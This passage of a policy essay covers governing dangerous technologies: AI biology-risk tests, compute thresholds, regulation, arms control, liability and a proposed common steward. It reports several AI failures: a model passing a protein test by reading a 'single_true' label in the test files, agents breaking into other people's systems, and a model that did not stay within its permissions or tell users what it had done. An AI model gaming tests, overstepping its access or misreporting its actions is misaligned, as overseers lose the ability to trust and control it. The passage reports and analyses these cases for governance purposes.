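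OpenAI's measurements for the upper threshold are still crude. One test asked models which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The models were not supposed to know that only one was correct, but some versions worked it out from a label in the test files containing "single_true", and OpenAI has retired the test. A newer test asks a model to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Lower scores are better, and a score of 9.40 would be a warning sign. Astra scored 13.13. OpenAI chose the warning level with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and calls the approach preliminary.

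The system card also includes results from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens. A version of Astra without safeguards gave the first answer to earn full credit on a test of evading DNA suppliers' order screening, though SecureBio's reviewers were unsure that it would work in practice.

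Knowing the answers does not guarantee being able to do the work, as Aum Shinrikyo discovered. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the best available experiment on this. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

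The trial had too few successes to rule out a worrying effect, though it does rule out a dramatic one. The results are consistent with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six, and a six-point rise would nearly double the rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

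The models dated from mid-2025, and the participants had little experience in using them well. No comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October. For now, the evidence of danger is much stronger in hacking than in biology, mainly because a model can carry out a computer attack itself, while a biological attack still needs someone with the manual skill to do the laboratory work. Automated laboratories would narrow this difference.

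### Computing power as a chokepoint

Instead of relying on companies' judgement, a government can try to control computing power. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Few companies can afford that, and a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. Training compute is also one of the few things anyone can estimate about a model before it exists. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶.

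But Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that needs C operations today will need C/gᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now. The last column assumes 1,000 H100 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. These chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

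| | Operations needed | Training time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years |
| In three years, with threefold yearly gains | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 43 days |
| In three years, with sixfold yearly gains | 4.6 × 10²³ | 5 days |

A fixed legal threshold therefore becomes less effective over time. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match today's 10²⁶-FLOP model with less compute than the EU's 10²⁵-FLOP threshold after about two years. If it grows sixfold each year, they could do so after about 15 months. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more universities and small companies, most of which are doing nothing dangerous.

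These figures probably exaggerate how easily a small group could catch up, because some improvements only work at large scale and many depend on staff whom few organisations can hire. The leading companies also use the same improvements to build even stronger models, so regulators who watch the biggest data centres will continue to see the most capable models first. Watching those data centres helps with dangers that only the world's strongest model poses. It doesn't help much with a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability, such as competent advice on making a pathogen, because reaching that level keeps getting cheaper whatever the leading companies do.

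Running a model takes chips too. AISI found that models attack better with a budget of 100 million tokens than with 10 million, so someone with a stolen model and a few chips can do less with it than a company with a data centre. The chip chokepoint should limit running models for longer than it limits training them.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China's own chip industry is probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

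### Four to seven months

Chinese models lag much less than Chinese chips do. AISI compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. It matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier on single hacking problems, but on cyber ranges it only matched a model released seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the general lag at about four months.

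If the same gap held for Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. It may take longer, because Astra was a large jump and needed an enormous amount of computation. Once such a model is available, the Blue and Red tiers will no longer restrict anyone willing to download it, since a little extra training removes its refusals. Restricted access therefore gives defenders a head start, currently of less than a year.

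A head start is valuable in software if people use it. The Firefox flaws are an encouraging example. According to TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA, a related search of the Linux operating system prepared repairs for 948 potential flaws at a cost of $1.2 million, which is under $1,300 each. An attacker with an equally good model could presumably find flaws as cheaply and would need only one that nobody had repaired, perhaps in a hospital or water company that installs updates once a year. A lag of a few months can justify releasing hacking abilities in stages, but it is too short to prepare for a biological threat, which is a reason never to release the weights of a model past CB-2.

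### Who can compel whom

OpenAI alone decided on Astra's launch, and it did slow down. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back a larger training run until 28 August, by which time it had set stricter security requirements. In late September it again paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. It also cancelled the release of an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model was not good enough at staying within its permissions or at telling users what it had done (Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on AFP).

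These pauses cost OpenAI money and are the best evidence that voluntary thresholds can change what a company does. But they came after agents had broken into other people's systems. A company can also revise its own voluntary rules without outside approval. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as Astra approached its highest level, though the new version might be stricter.

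| Arrangement | Whom it covers | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible removal from the market |
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
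| New York's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No legal penalty |
| Company frameworks | The company that wrote them | The company decides |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The law is weakest inside laboratories, where the July accident happened. Most of its duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so the Commission could keep Astra out of Europe but couldn't stop OpenAI from training it in Texas.

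California's law covers more of what AI companies do internally in one respect. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The state can penalize a company for violating its own framework or hiding an incident, but it cannot block a model's release. The maximum fine per violation is less than OpenAI reportedly spent on the Linux search.

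No US federal law requires a frontier model to pass a safety test before release. Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. An auditor could make a difference if it published its findings, since investors and insurers would read them, but nobody can take a signatory to court for ignoring it. Britain has no such law either. Its testing institute, AISI, probably knows more about dangerous capabilities than any other public body, but it depends on companies to give it their models.

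President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but he has started talking to China about it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims include sharing good practice in testing models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel would have been useful in July if the agents that broke into an American company had broken into a Chinese one instead.

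After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation. Neither country has offered to limit the training of its models, and Bessent said the understanding would not affect their competition for the lead.

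## Institutions for a whole class of technologies

The rules for uranium, nerve agents, synthetic DNA and frontier AI each cover one field. If a new danger falls outside these fields, no inspector or regulator is responsible for noticing it. A common steward would be responsible for the whole class of dangerous general-purpose technologies, including those that have no rules yet. But other bodies already do much of this work, so its proponents have to show which tasks a common steward would do better.

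### Scanning for new hazards

The US Congress gave this task to the executive branch in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, had published a complaint that federal agencies handled catastrophic threats separately and that nobody had ever assessed them together. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to consult officials from across the government, including NASA and the Treasury. According to the U.S. Code, their report to Congress must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years and list every potential threat, even very unlikely ones.

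The first report was due in December 2023. The department and FEMA requested it from a research centre that RAND operates, according to an account quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*. RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months late. It focuses on six hazards: asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and AI. These closely follow the examples Congress wrote into the Act, so the assessment reviewed known dangers more than it searched for new ones.

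The next report isn't due until December 2033. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes, but new technological risks can emerge between reports. Biologists published their warning about mirror bacteria only six weeks after the first report came out. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an interagency committee that the original bill would have created. The sections in the U.S. Code as of June 2025 create no such committee, and they give the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

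A steward could scan every year at little cost, but it would need a way to get answers from researchers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested a public watchdog that could commission outside reviews of hazardous physics experiments before anyone ran them. At the time, such reviews were ad hoc and often relied on researchers who wanted the experiment to go ahead.

### Deciding what goes on the list

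The closest existing process comes from the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires agencies to keep identifying emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The aim is to keep those technologies away from rivals, so agencies could easily overlook a technology that endangers everyone equally.

No law contains an admission test for the whole class. A reasonable one would ask five questions:

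1. Could the technology become useful across most of the economy?
2. Is it dual-use?
3. Is there a plausible route to a catastrophe, at a stated threshold?
4. Do existing rules leave that route open?
5. Could anyone do something useful about it now, through a chokepoint, verification or a defence?

The steward would propose controls if the answer to all five questions is yes, and would put the technology on a watch list if only the last answer is no. A narrow technology that fails the first question may still need a ban, but an ordinary treaty or product rule can provide one.

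The steward also has to take technologies off the list. American export controls on encryption outlived much of their usefulness, partly because officials didn't have to justify them again. A listing could expire after five years unless the steward publishes new reasons to keep it.

### Setting thresholds

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers have to show that their products meet the standard, and outsiders inspect them. AI relies mainly on companies' own rules.

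An institution responsible for several dangerous technologies could compare the safety standards of different fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. The same probability is the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the chance that a laboratory working on contagious bird flu would start a pandemic. If a meltdown killed 4,000 people and a pandemic killed 7 million, that probability would mean an average of 0.4 deaths a year from the reactor and 700 from the laboratory. The real gap is probably larger, because a containment building would stop most meltdowns from doing that much harm. Fouchier would dispute the laboratory figure, but no agency is currently required to compare the two risks.

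The steward should leave at least some technical triggers to specialists. It could decide what level of harm is tolerable, and the specialists could translate that into thresholds counted in nucleotides or training operations. These thresholds need frequent revision.

### Verifying compliance

The IAEA inspects nuclear material and the OPCW inspects chemical plants. A theory that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published in 2023 suggests that merging the two agencies and adding biology and AI would backfire, even though it might seem efficient.

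Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect the prospects for arms control. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to catch cheating. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon may learn secrets about many other things. Some technologies present both problems, so the close inspections needed to catch cheating could also expose those secrets.

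| | Few uses | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with limited or no inspection: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Missiles illustrate the first feature. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military one. The Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, so the two countries could limit missiles without inspections.

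Satellites, by contrast, became more versatile, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time. The five cases in the dead zone produced only one significant agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. This fits the theory well, but Vaynman and Volpe had to use their own judgment to categorize the technologies, and Cold War politics also affected many of the negotiations.

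They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone and consider the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. However, their study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and leaves out components such as microprocessors. It therefore offers little evidence on whether governments could agree to count AI chips, which would be easier than identifying what a model is for. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession, for example by prohibiting certain attacks, but acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. This may be acceptable for an attack on a satellite, but not for an engineered pandemic.

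If countries resist inspection because it could expose their secrets, they would find a merged inspectorate harder to accept than several separate ones. A team with access to a country's reactors, vaccine factories and data centres could learn far more than one that sees only the reactors. A steward could help separate inspectorates share laboratories and satellite images without giving any one of them access to everything.

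### Funding defences first

Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced differential technological development, the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a commercially valuable technology that needs no rare materials. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if a machine can copy itself in the wild. People can still influence which technology arrives first, so Bostrom wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to be ready before biological weapons spread.

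Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for governments and research funders. Anders Sandberg was one of the five contributors, and he develops the approach in a later chapter. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Locks on nuclear weapons, for example, require a code before anyone can arm the weapon. The American military resented them, and the codes may have been all zeros for years.
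- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology alone and reduce the harm it does, as vaccines do.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-destroying coolants did.

Sandberg gives an example of why the order in which technologies are invented matters. People could in principle have invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans. If they had, the Americas might have escaped the massive epidemics that followed European contact.

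Public money can speed up the development and adoption of protective technologies. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded the Safe Genes programme to control and reverse gene editing. Governments might also make air filters cheaper by buying them in bulk. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so a roughly thousandfold increase would cut the price by 89%. Not every product becomes cheaper so reliably.

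Defences have another advantage over bans. Because of the unilateralist's curse, a ban depends on everyone's restraint, but Sandberg points out that a beneficial action needs only one supporter. If ten funders each independently had a 20% chance of recognising a good defence, there would be an 89% chance that at least one paid for it. A steward that became the only funder would remove this advantage.

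### Buterin's decentralised version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees that defence should take priority but worries about who controls it. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his approach decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to central authorities. He cites Bostrom's surveillance scheme as an example of defence without decentralisation.

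Buterin argues that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and the unproven possibility that government-funded research started the pandemic.

He imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices can detect the virus within days. About 60% of people wear masks when the device beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out. If masks and isolation stopped all transmission from the 60% who comply, they would end any outbreak in which each patient would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others on average. If they stopped only half of it, the limit would be about 1.4. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the filters, which also protect people who ignore the advice.

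Decentralised defences are hard to sell if anyone may copy the design, though some private support exists. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a programme for defensive technology after Buterin's first essay on the subject. Buterin also proposes "deep funding", in which jurors compare two projects at a time and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other comparisons. He prefers small comparisons because people are bad at large ones. In one study, people would pay about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

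*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five independent kinds of attack and each defence had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 59%. Defences are still worth building, but the risk that at least one fails is a good reason to keep restrictions as well.

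### When protection and danger share the same research

The main objection to differential development is that the same research often produces both the protection and the danger. Vaccine designers need to know how a virus evades the immune system, but that knowledge would also help someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. People also misjudge what research can be used for. In the 1960s, Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, but American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

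Bostrom's original list is another reason for caution about sorting technologies into those to speed up and those to delay. In 2002 he recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with other risks, including those from nanotechnology. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would halt work on superintelligence, would put it first among the technologies to delay.

Sandberg replies that people can judge some technologies well enough. Physicists could foresee that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. He concedes that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise say it is one lens among others and cannot replace broader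 governance.

The objection is much weaker for finished products, because an air filter can't be used to start a pandemic, whatever research went into it. A steward could therefore spend confidently on filters, masks and secure software, but be much more careful about funding basic research labelled defensive.

Another dispute is whether to slow science as a whole. In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations get new capabilities first and use them for protection, while small, dangerous groups get them later. If capabilities grow at a rate g and small groups are T years behind, large organisations are (1 + g)ᵀ times as capable as small groups. With a 20-year lag, they are 1.8 times as capable at 3% growth and 3.2 times at 6%, so faster science makes people safer in this model.

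The model also allows for AI that gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they lack. The advantage of large organisations then becomes 1 / [(1 − x)/(1 + g)ᵀ + x]. If AI closes half the gap, the advantage is only 1.3 times at 3% growth and 1.5 times at 6%. Doubling growth from 3% to 6% therefore increases the advantage by 18%, compared with 78% without AI. The model measures relative advantage, and an increase in that offers little reassurance if one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

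*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds a reason to slow the deployment of a particular technology. Slower deployment gives people time to learn about the technology's harms and to build institutions or remedies, and harm may be harder to reduce once the technology is in wide use. A government could still fund research generously while limiting how quickly a risky product spreads.

Deciding the order in which to develop several technologies requires someone to consider them together. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together, because delaying AI alone could leave people facing the other two without AI's help. It acknowledges that such coordination may be difficult, and a regulator responsible only for AI would have no reason to attempt it.

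### Assigning liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 to 2065, governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if that runs out, all operators contribute to a common pool. The pool gives operators a financial stake in one another's safety, but the law caps their total liability at what the two layers provide, roughly $16 billion. Japan has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, so most of a similar bill would fall on taxpayers or victims.

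Even without a legal cap on liability, a company can escape most of the cost of a disaster it causes, because it can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100,000 a year. Liability alone would give it almost no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

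Seifert and colleagues would link liability costs to a company's size and revenue so that start-ups could afford to innovate. This makes sense when small companies can cause only small harms, but a biology laboratory with five employees could release the same virus as one with five thousand. Compulsory pooled insurance, with premiums based on the danger of the work, would suit this class of technologies better.

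Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would encourage hospitals and power companies to secure their computers. But it could punish organisations that were themselves victims, so a court would need to ask whether they had taken reasonable precautions.

### Responding to emergencies

Countries must tell the World Health Organization about a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments adopted a separate convention for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl in 1986. Both systems work best when officials know what kind of emergency they have. If hospital computers failed in a dozen countries at once, the cause might be a criminal, a software fault or an AI system acting on its own. A shared desk for all kinds of emergency could take the first report and bring in specialists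 before anyone knew the cause.

The 2022 American Act also requires federal agencies to prepare for a disaster so large that local governments have mostly stopped working and the military is too busy to help. FEMA has to run an exercise within a year of adding the strategy for such a disaster to federal plans, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise. But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for adding the strategy, so neither later deadline has a fixed date.

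A steward might also need a way to pause a technology. Buterin proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if AI became dangerous. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The permission would apply to every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company.

Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop AI, whether deliberately or by mistake. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown each year would be 14%. If two signatures were enough, the chance would fall below 0.02%, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop a real danger. Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap because he expects that about five years after a supercomputer can do something, a laptop will be able to do it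 too.

### The admission test for atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by putting molecules exactly where a design requires. Its most ambitious form, a general assembler, would turn a computer file, simple chemicals and energy into a large range of products. Researchers can move single atoms and fold DNA into precise shapes, but nobody has built a general assembler. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do.

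| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful across most of the economy? | Yes, if a general assembler works | Moderate |
| Dual use? | Yes, because the file determines the product | High |
| Plausible route to catastrophe? | Yes, through self-copying devices or an arms race | Low |
| Gap in existing rules? | Yes | Fairly high |
| Useful action now? | Research and monitoring, but no controls yet | Moderate |

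On the third question, Bostrom describes a laboratory that has just built an assembler when plans for destructive self-copying devices are already on the internet. If defences are much harder to build than the devices, he expects that somebody will eventually destroy the biosphere. That would kill far more than the 15% of the world's population that he later set as a threshold. But a factory doesn't need to make products that copy themselves outside it, and no experiment shows that such devices could survive in the open. Assemblers would also pose a less exotic danger by letting governments build ordinary weapons very quickly and cheaply.

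The treaties on chemical and biological weapons would probably not cover a mechanical device that was neither toxic nor biological. The 1977 convention against hostile environmental modification might cover some uses by a state at war, but not accidents or private groups.

By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, assemblers would start in the part of the table where intrusive inspection is possible, because their uses would be hard to tell apart but few industries would have them. If they succeeded, they would move into the dead zone, as satellites and biotechnology did, so the best time to agree on inspections would be soon after the first working machine. This stretches the theory, since Vaynman and Volpe left manufacturing methods out of their study. The first machines might also be a chokepoint, but only until customers could use one assembler to make another.

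Atomically precise manufacturing therefore belongs on the watch list. The steward would ask research funders to report relevant projects and would pay for studies of possible defences. It would reconsider controls if a laboratory built a machine that could make most of its own parts. The listing would expire after five years if there were no such progress and no new reason for concern.

Bostrom wants temporary limits on how people use assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until defences are ready. He would accept force as a last resort against a country that refused to join, even before it had attacked anyone. The steward's decisions should not authorise force, because governments would have a strong motive to manipulate the evidence if a listing could justify war.

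### Three designs for a common steward

The first design is a single international body with its own inspectors and the power to license technologies. The second keeps specialised regimes and links them through a small office that assigns new hazards to them. In the third, each country has its own agency, and the agencies share findings from their hazard scans.

| Problem | Single international body | Linked regimes | National agencies |
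|---|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | Worst, because the mandate could keep growing | Limited by each treaty | Varies by country |
| Concentrated power | High | Low | Low internationally, possibly high at home |
| Loss of expertise | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely in large countries |
| Hazards between regimes | Covered in principle | Covered if a regime accepts them | Noticed, but easy to ignore |

A vague scope matters most when a body has strong powers. The 2022 Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This definition is good enough for a report, but a licensing authority could interpret it to cover almost any technology it disliked. Such an authority would need a numerical threshold and a court that could overrule its decisions.

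A single body would also concentrate secrets and authority. Governments rejected international ownership of nuclear plants in 1946, when the plan covered one industry and only one country had the bomb. They would probably be even less willing to hand over several industries that their economies depend on.

American experience suggests that expertise can suffer in a merger. In 2003 the government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, which focused mainly on terrorism. After the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many critics partly blamed the merger, and Congress gave the agency more independence the next year. The 2022 Act explicitly preserves FEMA's authority over civilian emergencies.

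Linked regimes would avoid most of these problems, and they have a modest precedent. A UN Security Council committee oversees how countries carry out Resolution 1540. It reviews national laws and helps governments improve them, but it has no inspectors. It also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so nobody could expect it to address a problem such as mirror bacteria.

National agencies could start soonest because they don't need a treaty. Seifert and colleagues propose combining them with an international licensing regime for innovations too risky for open experimentation. Without a common rule, a company could move to the most permissive country, which would not be obliged to act on a shared warning.

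Linked regimes therefore look like the best design to aim for, with shared national scanning as the first step. The linking office could be small. When it found a new hazard, it would name the regime that seemed best placed to deal with it. That regime would then have, say, 90 days to accept the job or publish its reasons for refusing. If every regime refused, the office would report the gap to governments. It could not make anyone act, but there would be a record that officials had been warned. The office's members should serve fixed terms, and governments should be able to dismiss them.
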